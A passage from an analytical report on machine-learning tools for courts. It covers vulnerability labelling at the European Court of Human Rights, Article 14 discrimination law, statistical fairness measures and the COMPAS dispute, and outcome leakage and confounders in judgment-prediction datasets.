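One explanation is that "vulnerable" turned from an ordinary adjective into something closer to a legal term. *The protection of vulnerable groups and individuals*, an analysis of all 557 cases up to January 2014 that contain the word or its variants, found a marked increase in reasoning based on vulnerability. Heri counted the Court's references to vulnerability under Article 3 and found almost none before the late 1990s and a peak of 76 in 2016. The number of judgments finding a violation of Article 3 grew in step with these references until 2016, so part of the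 increase reflects a larger caseload. The mix of applicants also changed, as migration cases became more common between 2010 and 2018.

After 2016 the number of references to vulnerability fell. Heri suggests that the concept had helped judges agree on wider protection, and that the Court could then cite those precedents without using the word. For example, the Court did not mention vulnerability in *Tsarpelas v Greece* (2018), but in a later judgment it cited the case as one about vulnerability. A search for "vulne*" would have missed it. If this practice spreads, a dataset built by keyword search will miss more and more of the cases in which vulnerability influences the Court's reasoning.

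Such changes matter because a classifier learns how common each label is, as well as what the labelled cases look like. A model trained on cases before mid-2015, when most applicants had no label, would tend to flag too few applicants in later cases. Tuning on the cases from 2015 and 2016 may have corrected some of this. A court that trained a model on VECHR and used it today would have no recent labelled cases for similar tuning, because the Article 3 labels stop in February 2019.

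### Missed people and false flags

Whether a missed case or a false flag is worse depends on what the flag is for. Suppose the Court's registry used a model to find urgent cases. If the model missed a vulnerable applicant, the case could wait behind less pressing ones, and the applicant would probably never learn why. If a lawyer checked each flag, a false one would take up some of the lawyer's time. Missed cases are therefore worse in this setting, but false flags also matter, because moving one application up the queue moves others down. Heri makes a similar point about housing for asylum seekers. When places are scarce, prioritising particularly vulnerable people leaves the rest at greater risk of homelessness.

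Xu and colleagues suggest that a model with high recall could help applicants strengthen their legal arguments, but their paper does not provide the evidence, because it reports neither precision nor recall. The claim depends on how many false flags come with the extra recall. A program that called every applicant in the Article 3 test set vulnerable would have perfect recall, and 69 per cent of its flags would be correct, because 74 of the 108 cases have a label. If it flagged every case in VECHR for reproductive health, 99 per cent of those flags would be wrong.

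A model that flags vulnerability could still plausibly help lawyers who are drafting applications. They can discard a bad suggestion in seconds, and a good one might reveal an argument for shifting the burden of proof. The danger is that a lawyer would trust a blank result and leave out an argument that the Court would have accepted. Another problem is that VECHR's models learned from statements of facts that the Court's staff wrote, usually once they knew the result, and an applicant's own account will look different.

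The paper's ethics statement also says that labelling applicants as vulnerable is not harmful, because it is "done from a legally theoretical perspective" and aims to support them. This is mostly convincing for a research dataset based on public judgments, though the documents contain applicants' real names and the labels make it easier to pick out those in a sensitive category. The argument is much less convincing for a working tool. Gilodi, Albert and Nienaber (2022) review research on migration policy in which vulnerability became a means of discrimination or control once authorities built it into social programmes. They cite the argument that the concept's obvious good intentions make it "immune from scrutiny", which, if correct, makes the aim of supporting applicants a weak safeguard.

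According to the statement, there is also little risk of people gaming the system, because reverse-engineering a model is worthwhile only if the system is fully automated and highly accurate, and these models were not. The point about accuracy will no longer hold as models improve.

Legal scholars raised the problem of stereotyping well before anyone built a classifier. Lourdes Peroni and Alexandra Timmer published an early study of "vulnerable groups" in the Court's case law. Summarising their article in *New publications*, Timmer (2014) writes that the concept could bring the Court closer to a more robust idea of equality, but has inherent difficulties and should be used reflectively. According to Heri, they warn that the Court may treat people paternalistically, stigmatise them or cast them as victims, and treat many people's experiences as if they were the same. *Pretty v the United Kingdom*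 (2002) shows why someone might object to being called vulnerable. Diane Pretty, who was terminally ill, wanted an assurance that the authorities would not prosecute her husband for helping her to die. The government defended the ban on assisted suicide as a protection for vulnerable people. Pretty replied that she was not vulnerable, and that it was offensive to assume everyone in her position was.

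A classifier is prone to the same mistake because it generalises from groups. If most asylum seekers in its training data have the label "migration", the word "asylum" alone may trigger a flag, whatever the person's circumstances. It can also learn stereotypes from the judgments. A judge writing for Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the Court, conceded that judges are not always immune to stereotypes.

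Heri advises the Court to examine how and why particular people have become vulnerable "instead of employing vulnerability as a label". VECHR's seven categories are such labels, although they were meant for research. A tool that pointed a lawyer to the relevant passages, such as those describing an applicant's illness or isolation in detention, would come closer to what Heri recommends. The models of 2023 could not do this reliably, since the words that most influenced their predictions overlapped little with the passages that the former case lawyer had marked.

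## What does equal treatment require of a classifier?

Lawyers often sum up equal treatment as treating like cases alike. Since no two cases are identical, the rule depends on which differences matter. A judge can decide which ones matter after hearing the case, but the developers of a classifier decide much of this in advance, when they choose the features. If a risk tool records only how many convictions a defendant has, it will treat two people with three convictions each as alike, regardless of what they did or why.

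### Discrimination under Article 14

An applicant can invoke Article 14 together with another Convention right if the facts fall within that right's general area, even if the state did not breach that right. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 14 of the Convention* (2025) gives the example of appeals. Article 6 does not oblige a state to set up appeal courts, but a state that has them may not deny some people access without a legitimate reason. By the same logic, a national court that used a classifier to give vulnerable people faster hearings would presumably have to do so without discrimination, even if nobody had a right to a faster hearing. Article 14 binds states, not the Strasbourg Court, but a lower standard for the Court's own software would be hard to justify.

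Direct discrimination means treating people in relevantly similar situations differently because of an identifiable characteristic, such as sex or religion. The state can justify the difference if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. Latvia, for example, breached Article 14 by refusing prison leave to all men in closed prisons. A classifier that lowered a person's chance of bail because they were recorded as Roma would discriminate directly, but developers rarely build such classifiers. Indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group much more than others, is a more realistic danger.

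The leading case is *D.H. and Others v the Czech Republic* (2007). Eighteen Roma children from the Ostrava region complained that the authorities had placed them in special schools for children with learning disabilities, where the curriculum was more basic. Psychological tests determined which children were recommended for these schools, and every child sat the same tests. In Ostrava, 50.3 per cent of Roma pupils were in special schools, compared with 1.8 per cent of other pupils. These figures came from questionnaires to head teachers, and the government objected that they reflected the head teachers' opinions. The Court accepted that the figures might not be entirely reliable, but the government had offered no others, and independent bodies had confirmed the trend.

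The Court held that statistics are enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination if they appear reliable and significant on critical examination. The state must then show that the difference results from objective factors unrelated to ethnic origin. Applicants do not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. The Czech government pointed to the test results, but its own authorities had acknowledged that the tests were designed for the majority population and that Roma children of average or above-average intellect often failed them. The Court found "a danger that the tests were biased" without judging their scientific validity, and that danger was enough to defeat the government's justification. Because the system had harmed Roma children as a group, the Court found a violation for each applicant without examining their individual cases.

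A test that sorts children into two kinds of school is close to a classifier, so the judgment suggests how the Court might approach one. Under that approach, the state could not defend a model by saying it runs the same computation on everyone. The people affected would not need to know how the model works to challenge it, but they would need figures on whom it flags. Those may be hard to get if the court using the model keeps no record of ethnicity.

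In *Salay v Slovakia* (2025), a similar case, the Court said that where past placement procedures were biased, the state must show that its tests can determine a child's ability fairly and objectively. It cited a report that up to half of the Roma children in special education were there by mistake, so the tests, viewed as a classifier, may have had a precision as low as 50 per cent for Roma children. A national institute had found Salay's development to be within the normal range, but the authorities retested him four months later and kept him in a special class. Merel Vrancken, writing for Strasbourg Observers, objects that the Court recognises the danger of biased tests without questioning the practice of testing. The same objection applies to audits of classifiers, because an error rate cannot show whether a court should be sorting people this way at all.

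### Different cases and group traits

Equal treatment can also require a court to distinguish between people. In *Thlimmenos v Greece* (2000), the applicant was a Jehovah's Witness who had gone to prison for refusing to wear a military uniform. Greek law barred anyone convicted of a serious crime from becoming a chartered accountant. The government argued that the rule was neutral because it was general, and that officials could not inquire into the reasons for a conviction, but the Court held that states also violate Article 14 when, without justification, they "fail to treat differently persons whose situations are significantly different". A religious refusal to wear a uniform does not suggest that someone would be a dishonest accountant. Officials had no discretion under the law, but the state was responsible for passing it without suitable exceptions.

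A risk score with a single yes-or-no field for serious convictions would repeat Greece's mistake in *Thlimmenos* by ignoring the reason for the conviction. After that judgment, a government would struggle to excuse the result by saying that the software had no field for the reason.

The judgment also explains why removing sex, ethnicity and similar traits from a model's input is a poor way to achieve equality. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, call this approach "somewhat naive", because other data often reveal the trait. For instance, American risk tools include age, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out a trait can also hurt the group this was meant to protect, as when a tool that ignores sex overstates women's risk of reoffending.

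A protected trait, such as ethnicity, is often part of the legal basis for finding an applicant vulnerable. In *D.H.* the Court described Roma as a disadvantaged and vulnerable minority because of their history, and said they require special protection. Two of VECHR's categories, discrimination and reproductive health, depend directly on such traits. If developers of a vulnerability classifier deleted every mention of these traits, they would delete much of the evidence. The classifier might recover some of it from indirect clues, such as a mention of a caravan site, but it would then work better for applicants whose files happened to contain them.

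Flagging everyone who has a trait would be just as crude. Ethnicity may matter a great deal when a Roma applicant is fighting eviction from a caravan site, and not at all when another is disputing a company's tax bill. A useful model has to take the trait into account together with the situation, which is harder than ignoring the trait or flagging it every time.

### The contrast with US law

Winter (2022) observes in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* that legal systems distinguish direct from indirect discrimination in remarkably similar ways. American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact. The definitions are close, but the US Constitution gives much less protection against disparate impact than Article 14 does.

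*Washington v. Davis* (1976), like *D.H.*, concerned a test that was the same for everyone. Black applicants to the police in Washington, D.C. failed a written test far more often than white applicants. The US Supreme Court held that this alone did not violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that the applicants had to show a discriminatory purpose. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), the Court upheld a death sentence despite a study finding that defendants in Georgia were more likely to receive one if their victim was white. The study did not prove that anyone had acted with a discriminatory purpose in McCleskey's own case. Some American statutes prohibit unjustified disparate impact, notably in employment, but a defendant who challenges a risk score on constitutional grounds would probably need evidence of discriminatory purpose.

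The US Constitution is stricter about the explicit use of race. Courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly tailored measure, and Winter notes that measures rarely survive it. If a model makes more errors for one racial group, developers can give each group its own threshold, but this is legally risky because it treats people differently by race.

Article 14 is less restrictive, since it allows states to treat groups differently to correct "factual inequalities" and sometimes requires them to do so. However, *D.H.* repeats that no difference in treatment based exclusively or decisively on ethnic origin can be justified. It is unclear how the Court would apply these two principles to a threshold that varied by ethnic group.

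### Why the measures conflict

Computer scientists have proposed many statistical tests of equal treatment. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz explain that most tests for groups compare one of three things. The simplest is the share of people flagged in each group, which is the measure used in the Ostrava figures. The other two depend on whether the flags were right.

Predictive parity requires flags to have the same precision in each group. If 70 per cent of flagged men go on to reoffend, predictive parity holds only if 70 per cent of flagged women do too. Equalised odds requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be the same in each group. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who don't reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share not flagged among people who do.

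The two demands usually conflict, though both sound reasonable, and school algebra is enough to show why. N is the number of people in a group, and p is the base rate, the share who reoffend. PPV (positive predictive value) is precision, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

1. Np people reoffend, and the model flags Np × (1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives.
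2. Since precision is the share of flags that are right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. The number of false positives is therefore Np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. N(1 − p) people do not reoffend. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates. Take 1,000 people in each group, a precision of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3:

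| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Missed | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Precision | 70% | 70% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |

A person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a comparable person in group B. The developers could reduce group A's false positive rate to 12.9 per cent while keeping precision at 70 per cent, but the model would then miss 350 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 150. If they kept the false negative rate at 30 per cent instead, precision in group A would have to rise to about 84 per cent, and a flag would no longer indicate the same probability of reoffending in both groups.

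Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required the score to be calibrated within each group. They also required reoffenders to have the same average score, y, in both groups, and non-reoffenders to have the same average score, x, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, p, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every reoffender scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

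Base rates in criminal justice are rarely equal. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, cites a study of American youth justice in which 40.4 per cent of Black and 33.8 per cent of white young people in Florida returned to the system, compared with 33.0 and 19.9 per cent in Virginia. Russell attributes such gaps to structural factors, including past housing and policing policies. Many official evaluations of risk tools do not report base rates by race, so readers cannot tell how large a conflict to expect.

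### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova's formula helps explain an argument about COMPAS, the commercial risk tool. In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. The tool's workings were secret, but reporters could compare people's scores with their later arrests. *Predicting Crime*, a teaching case study that reworks the data, counts 7,214 defendants in the main file. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

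Sixty-one per cent of people with such a score were arrested for a new offence within two years, but only 20 per cent of predictions of violent crime came true. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the accompanying technical article (Larson, Mattu and colleagues 2016), reported ProPublica's main finding, that the tool was right about Black and white defendants at similar rates but made different kinds of mistake about each group.

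| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, but had a higher-risk score (false positive rate) | 23.5% | 44.9% |
| Reoffended, but had a low-risk score (false negative rate) | 47.7% | 28.0% |
| Share of higher-risk people who reoffended (precision) | 59% | 63% |
| Share of low-risk people who reoffended | 29% | 35% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been scored as higher risk, while white reoffenders were more likely than black reoffenders to have been scored as low risk.

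The company behind COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied in July 2016 in a report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They emphasised the last two rows because a judge who sees a score does not yet know who will reoffend and needs to know how often people with that score do. By this measure, a higher-risk score was nearly equally reliable for both groups and, if anything, slightly more reliable for Black defendants. They also found that COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each group. They attributed the gap in false positive rates to the difference in base rates, which ProPublica had not taken into account.

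ProPublica and Northpointe had both calculated correctly. Putting ProPublica's figures into Chouldechova's formula gives base rates of about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With base rates that far apart and a tool this inaccurate, Northpointe could not have equalised both false positive and false negative rates without making a higher-risk score correspond to a different likelihood of reoffending in each group.

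*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake made COMPAS's precision look better than it was but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds, while the precision figures in Northpointe's defence are too high, though they could still be similar for both groups.

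Both sides also rely on data about arrests rather than crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some people are recorded as reoffenders only because the police watched them more closely. A score can therefore satisfy predictive parity for arrests without doing so for crimes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a review of 11 studies in which pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, although three studies found them less accurate for defendants of colour. That review relied on predictive parity, and equalised odds might have given different results.

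Better prediction makes the gaps smaller, so the proofs do not show that large gaps are inevitable. Nor do they show that COMPAS was fair. In the worked example, if precision rose to 0.9 and the false negative rate fell to 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10 and 4.3 per cent, a gap of under six points instead of 17. The formula holds for any sorting of people into two categories, including a judge's bail decisions, though it is rarely possible to calculate a judge's error rates.

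Winter describes a more hopeful study, in which Kleinberg and a different group of colleagues trained a model on 758,027 defendants in New York City. In one simulation, they kept the judges' overall detention rate but made release rates equal for all races, and the model still reduced missed hearings and new arrests by 23 per cent compared with the judges. In another, the model kept the crime rate the same as under the judges' decisions while jailing about 41 per cent fewer Black defendants. These simulated gains would depend on judges following the model, but they suggest that the judges were some way from the limits that the proofs set, and that both accuracy and equality could improve.

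### Are unequal error rates unfair in themselves?

Since a tool usually can't satisfy both measures, philosophers and lawyers have asked which one, if either, measures fairness. Deborah Hellman argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that predictive parity is the wrong measure of fairness. It ensures that a score is equally good evidence about everyone, which matters for what a judge should believe. But fairness usually concerns what the judge does, and an action can be unfair even when the belief behind it is well founded.

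Hellman puts more weight on the ratio of false positives to false negatives. A false positive burdens the defendant and a false negative burdens potential victims, so the ratio reflects how a system trades one against the other. In ProPublica's data there were about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, but about three for every four among white defendants. This suggests that the trade-off was less favorable to Black defendants. Hellman treats such a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness but does not claim that it is unfair in itself. Hellman also argues that US law leaves more room than many assume for using race within a model to make it more accurate.

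Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that none of the measures he considers is a requirement of fairness, except possibly calibration. Hedden imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It uses all the relevant information and nothing else, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone. The people are then divided between two rooms. If the first room has ten coins with an 80 per cent chance of heads and ten with a 20 per cent chance, and the second has ten with a 60 per cent chance and ten with a 40 per cent chance, half the coins in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate will be about 20 per cent in the first room and 40 per cent in the second, and precision will be about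 80 and 60 per cent. The algorithm therefore violates both equalised odds and predictive parity.

In *People Are Not Coins* (2022), Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and colleagues point out that Hedden's algorithm uses information about each individual coin, whereas a risk tool assesses a person using data about other, similar people. People assessed this way may have a moral claim, which coin holders lack, that the resulting mistakes not fall mainly on one group. So even if equal error rates are unnecessary in the coin case, they could still be necessary for tools like COMPAS.

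This reply shows that Hedden's conclusion does not automatically apply to courts, but false positive rates are also a flawed measure because they can fall without anyone being better off. Suppose the police in group A's area arrested another 500 people who posed no risk, and the tool correctly scored them all as low risk. Group A's false positive rate would fall from 30 to 15 per cent, even though 500 more people had been arrested for little reason.

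A classifier can be calibrated and still discriminate, as Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel explain in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018). A bank that wanted to avoid lending to Black customers could score applicants only by the average default rate in their neighbourhood, ignoring their income and credit history. Its scores could still be perfectly calibrated. A tool can therefore pass this test even after its designers have discarded information that would have helped individuals in a disadvantaged group.

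Hellman's modest position seems the most defensible for courts. Unequal error rates are evidence that something may be wrong, and the cause could be bad data, a poor choice of features or a real difference in circumstances. *D.H.* is similar, since a large statistical gap obliges the state to explain it but does not settle the case.

### Measuring a vulnerability classifier

Participants in the COMPAS debate assume that a flag harms the person who receives it. If a court's registry used a model to find vulnerable applicants, and a lawyer checked each flag, a flag would usually benefit the applicant. Russell draws a similar distinction within criminal justice. A false positive that leads to detention is a serious harm, while one that leads to mentoring or help finding work is likely to be less harmful, though it may waste resources.

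Equal recall across groups is the best measure here because missing a vulnerable applicant is the worse error. Computer scientists call this equality of opportunity, and it is one of the two conditions of equalised odds. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz illustrate it with bank loans, where people who would repay would have the same chance of getting a loan whichever group they belong to.

Equal flag rates would be a poor test of equal treatment here, because asylum seekers in detention are more often vulnerable than companies' shareholders, and *Thlimmenos* forbids treating significantly different people the same. Equal false positive rates matter less here than they did for COMPAS. Suppose 60 per cent of applicants in one group and 20 per cent in another are vulnerable, and the model has 80 per cent recall and precision for both. It will wrongly flag 30 per cent of the non-vulnerable people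 in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, by Chouldechova's formula. This gap is wider than the one ProPublica found, but its main effect is that a lawyer reads some files in the first group unnecessarily.

Precision still matters because if flags for one group were often wrong, lawyers might start to dismiss them, and the vulnerable people in that group would lose the benefit of good recall. Precision matters more when flags give access to something scarce, such as housing.

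A court would also need to set a minimum level of recall, because a model can have equal recall across groups and still miss nine in ten vulnerable applicants. If recall is too low for one type of vulnerability, the developers could lower the threshold for that type. This would cause more false alarms, but it would avoid setting different thresholds for different ethnic groups.

Measuring recall by group takes more data than researchers now have. VECHR's Article 3 test set contains only 74 cases with a vulnerability label. If ten of them came from one group, missing one more would lower that group's recall by ten percentage points. Even with 100 vulnerable applicants in each of two groups and recall of about 80 per cent, the difference in recall between the groups would have to exceed about 11 points before researchers could confidently rule out chance.

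The labels may also be biased. If the Court has been slower to recognise vulnerability in one group, a model could reproduce that pattern and still show equal recall. A better test would ask several experts to read the facts without the Court's reasoning and decide who was vulnerable, although they would sometimes disagree.

The stage at which a court measures recall also matters. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz argue that a prediction is neither fair nor unfair until somebody acts on it, so fairness is a property of the whole decision system. A model might have equal recall for Roma and other applicants while the lawyers who check its flags reject more of those for Roma applicants. The registry would therefore have to record the lawyers' decisions as well as the model's flags. If an applicant in a national court relied on *D.H.* and showed that the system rarely flagged people from a particular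 group, these records would be the natural evidence for the state to produce in response.

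## What do models trained on past judgments learn?

Most models of court decisions learn from published judgments, because courts rarely publish the documents that the parties filed. Researchers usually use the judgment's statement of facts as the model's input and the outcome as the label. The court that decided the case also wrote the statement of facts, so a model can score well without learning how facts lead to outcomes, by picking up traces of the outcome in the statement or even of the way the court lays out its documents.

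### How a court writes the facts

The facts in a judgment differ from what anyone knew when the case began. As Medvedeva and McBride explain, each side revises its account in response to the other's, and witnesses may change their evidence at the hearing. If the accounts conflict, the court decides which to accept. It also leaves out facts that are irrelevant to the legal rules it applies. Suppose an employee says she lost her job because she complained about safety, and her employer says it was cutting costs. If the tribunal believes her, its statement of facts may describe the complaint in detail and barely mention the company's finances. A lawyer advising her before the hearing would have had both accounts and could not have known which one the tribunal would accept.

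In Strasbourg, court staff draft the statement of facts during the proceedings but finalise it only after the judges have decided. The text can therefore fit the result even if nobody slants it deliberately. Researchers call this problem leakage, meaning that the input contains clues to the outcome that would not exist before the decision. They can delete a sentence announcing that a claim succeeded, but they cannot easily undo the court's choice of which facts to include.

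### Early results from Strasbourg

*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues, 2016) presented the first systematic attempt to predict the Court's decisions from text. The study used 584 cases about torture and ill-treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The Court found a violation in half of them, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The model gave a weight to each common word sequence and each group of related words, then added up the weights. It was right in 79 per cent of cases on average.

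The model was 76 per cent accurate when given only the factual background, but only 62 per cent accurate when given only the section containing the legal arguments. Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. A more mundane explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the legal section was missing from 360 of the 584 cases, so the model often had no legal arguments to work with.

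They also admitted that the Court might word the facts to suit the outcome it preferred, but they had no access to the original applications. They defended their method by noting that the Court usually takes its facts from national judgments and that the parties seldom dispute them in Strasbourg. This reasonably answers the worry that the facts are slanted, but it doesn't rule out clues to the outcome in phrasing and layout, which no party would think to dispute.

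Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras (2019), in *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, used about 11,500 cases and more powerful models. They trained the models on cases up to 2013 and tested them on cases from 2014 to 2018. A hierarchical version of BERT, the kind of model later tested on VECHR, reached a macro-F1 of 82.0 out of 100 at identifying whether the Court had found any violation. A simpler model based on word counts reached 71.8. Identifying which articles the state had violated was much harder, and the hierarchical model's micro-F1 was 60.0. For articles with fewer than 50 training cases, it found only 5 per cent of the violations.

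Chalkidis and colleagues also checked whether their models relied on irrelevant details. In a case about a police beating, one model gave weight to "concussion" and "bruises", but also to "Kharkiv", the city where it happened. They replaced the names of people, places and organisations with general tags and retrained the models. The best model's score fell from 82.0 to 80.1, which they took as a sign of bias. Most of the other models' scores changed by less than a point. Later work on the same dataset found much more serious problems than names.

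### Documents from before the judgment

The obvious remedy is to test models on documents written before the decision. The Strasbourg court publishes such documents for communicated cases, often years before it decides them. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues matched these documents to the later decisions. They trained one set of models on the facts from the final decisions and another on the communicated versions of the same cases. In each experiment they trained on earlier years and tested on the next. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100.

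| Test year | Hierarchical BERT, final facts | Hierarchical BERT, communicated cases | Word-based model, final facts | Word-based model, communicated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 82 | 66 | 75 | 64 |
| 2017 | 84 | 66 | 78 | 65 |
| 2018 | 83 | 67 | 78 | 66 |
| 2019 | 92 | 64 | 79 | 65 |
| 2020 | 56 | 60 | 62 | 61 |

From 2016 to 2019, hierarchical BERT scored between 16 and 28 points lower on the earlier documents than on the final texts, and it lost nearly all its advantage over the simpler model. That advantage seems to have come from something that only the final texts contained. The results for 2020 do not fit this pattern. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length and vocabulary of the cases, the mix of states and the Court's policies, but could not explain the difference.

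Leakage probably does not account for the whole drop, because communicated cases also contain less of the information that will legitimately decide the outcome. They summarise the applicant's version of events before the government has replied. Length matters less, since the final facts were only slightly longer, and the word-based model did about as well as before when the researchers trimmed them to match.

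Medvedeva and McBride found the same contrast across the field. The 12 papers in their survey that used suitable data covered nine courts and reported scores between 56 and 79 per cent, whereas many papers that relied on judgments claimed more than 90 per cent. They argue that the most dependable test is to make predictions for pending cases and wait for the court to decide. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a public website that does this for the Strasbourg court and shows the forecasts next to the eventual decisions.

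### Leakage in employment tribunal claims

Most courts do not publish anything like communicated cases, so *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much leakage matters when judgments are the only source. The study uses 33,158 claims from 13,253 decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal. One decision may deal with several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, and each can have a different result.

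The models classified each claim as "win", "lose" or "other" using a description of a few words and a summary of the facts, which was typically about 80 words or word pieces long. "Other" covers results such as an order for more evidence. DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model, extracted the outcomes of 32,030 claims for training. A human expert with access to the full judgments labelled the remaining 1,128, which formed the test set.

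The summaries came from the earlier CLC-UKET project and were written under instructions to leave out the outcome. Two law PhD students specialising in employment law checked the test set for places where the outcome was revealed anyway. At least one of them marked such leakage in 289 claims, or about a quarter. All but one of the trained models did better on these claims than on the rest. The exception used only single words, probably too little to pick up clues such as "was unfairly dismissed", which depend on several words together.

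Watson and colleagues then examined their best word-based model, which used 5,000 three-word phrases. They asked DeepSeek which phrases might reveal the outcome, and it flagged 200, including "claimant failed to". They then ran three experiments. First, they trained a model on the 200 phrases alone to test whether leakage was enough to predict outcomes. Second, they deleted the phrases from the test claims but kept the original model, to measure how much it relied on them. Third, they deleted the phrases before training to test whether a model could predict outcomes without them.

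| Model or people tested | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.3 |
| Model trained on the 200 flagged phrases alone | 56.1 |
| Original model, flagged phrases deleted from the test claims | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.6 |
| The law PhD students, given the same summaries and descriptions | about 51 |

A model given only 4 per cent of the phrases came within about six points of the original and beat the PhD students. A court that compared only the scores might conclude that this model understood employment law better than the students did. But the model retrained without the flagged phrases lost less than a point, so the original did not need them to reach its score. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments remain usable for research if researchers check them for leakage.

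Both findings depend on the list of phrases, whose accuracy is doubtful. A law professor and a PhD candidate independently checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73 per cent of them. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67 per cent and with the professor on only 53 per cent, when chance alone would give about 50 per cent. Watson and colleagues reply that their experiments need a list that covers many strong clues, even if some entries are wrong.

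That reply does not settle how to interpret the 56.1. One flagged phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages, and a claimant could write it on the first form. If wage claims succeed more often than others, a model may legitimately use the phrase. The score for the 200 phrases may therefore reflect some information about the type of claim as well as leakage.

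The 61.6 may be too favourable for the opposite reason, because the retrained model may still have had other clues. DeepSeek cleared 4,800 phrases, and the reviewers checked only ten of them. The phrases also overlap, so deleting "claimant failed to" would not remove "the claimant failed" unless DeepSeek had flagged that too. And no list of phrases can correct for the tribunal's selection of facts. The experiments show that obvious giveaways are enough for a respectable score and that this model did not need the ones on the list, but they do not show how it would perform on a claim form.

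### Finding and suppressing confounders

Even without leakage, a model can be right for a bad reason if it relies on confounders, which are features that correlate with the outcome in the data but aren't legal reasons for it. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (Santosh, Xu and colleagues, 2022) looks for confounders in the dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues built.

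The researchers found that the "violation" and "no violation" cases came largely from different kinds of document. Of the 3,549 training cases labelled "no violation", 2,608 were applications that the Court had declared inadmissible, for example because the applicant had missed a deadline. The Court had not decided in these cases whether the state violated anyone's rights. Nearly all of these texts began with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In full judgments this information appears in an earlier section, which the dataset left out. As a result, the word "represented" occurred in 68 per cent of the "no violation" texts and only 17 per cent of the "violation" texts. When the researchers inserted the word into the facts of a case with a violation, trained models changed their prediction to "no violation".

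The paragraph numbers were an even stronger clue. Because full judgments have that earlier section, their facts start at a higher number, around six on average compared with two for the other group. A model trained with the numbers scored 81.2, but 51.2 when the researchers removed them from the test cases, which suggests that much of its apparent skill at human rights law had come from the numbering. Medvedeva and colleagues also counted some inadmissible applications as "no violation", so differences in layout may have inflated their results for final texts too.

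Two other confounders were less visible. The facts averaged 55 sentences in cases with a violation and 35 in cases without one, and the mix of respondent states differed between the two groups. A judge is not allowed to find against a state because the file is long or because of which state it is, but training a model to match outcomes does not discourage it from using these differences.

The researchers found the state and length effects by comparing the two groups of cases. To find suspicious words, they used a simple model to help a human expert:

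1. They trained a small decision tree to predict the outcome from the words in a text.
2. They recorded the words the tree used, deleted them from the data and trained another tree. Repeating this brought out predictive words that stronger ones had hidden.
3. A specialist in the Court's case law divided the resulting list into legally relevant words and distractions.

This takes much less of the expert's time than marking up thousands of cases. For the task of identifying any violation, the distractions included "represented", "national", "lawyer" and "mr". The expert treated a word as relevant only if it could enter legal reasoning by itself. This strict test excluded "religious" for one task and "detained" for another. Detention is central to many complaints, so a model that had to ignore such words might lose legally important information.

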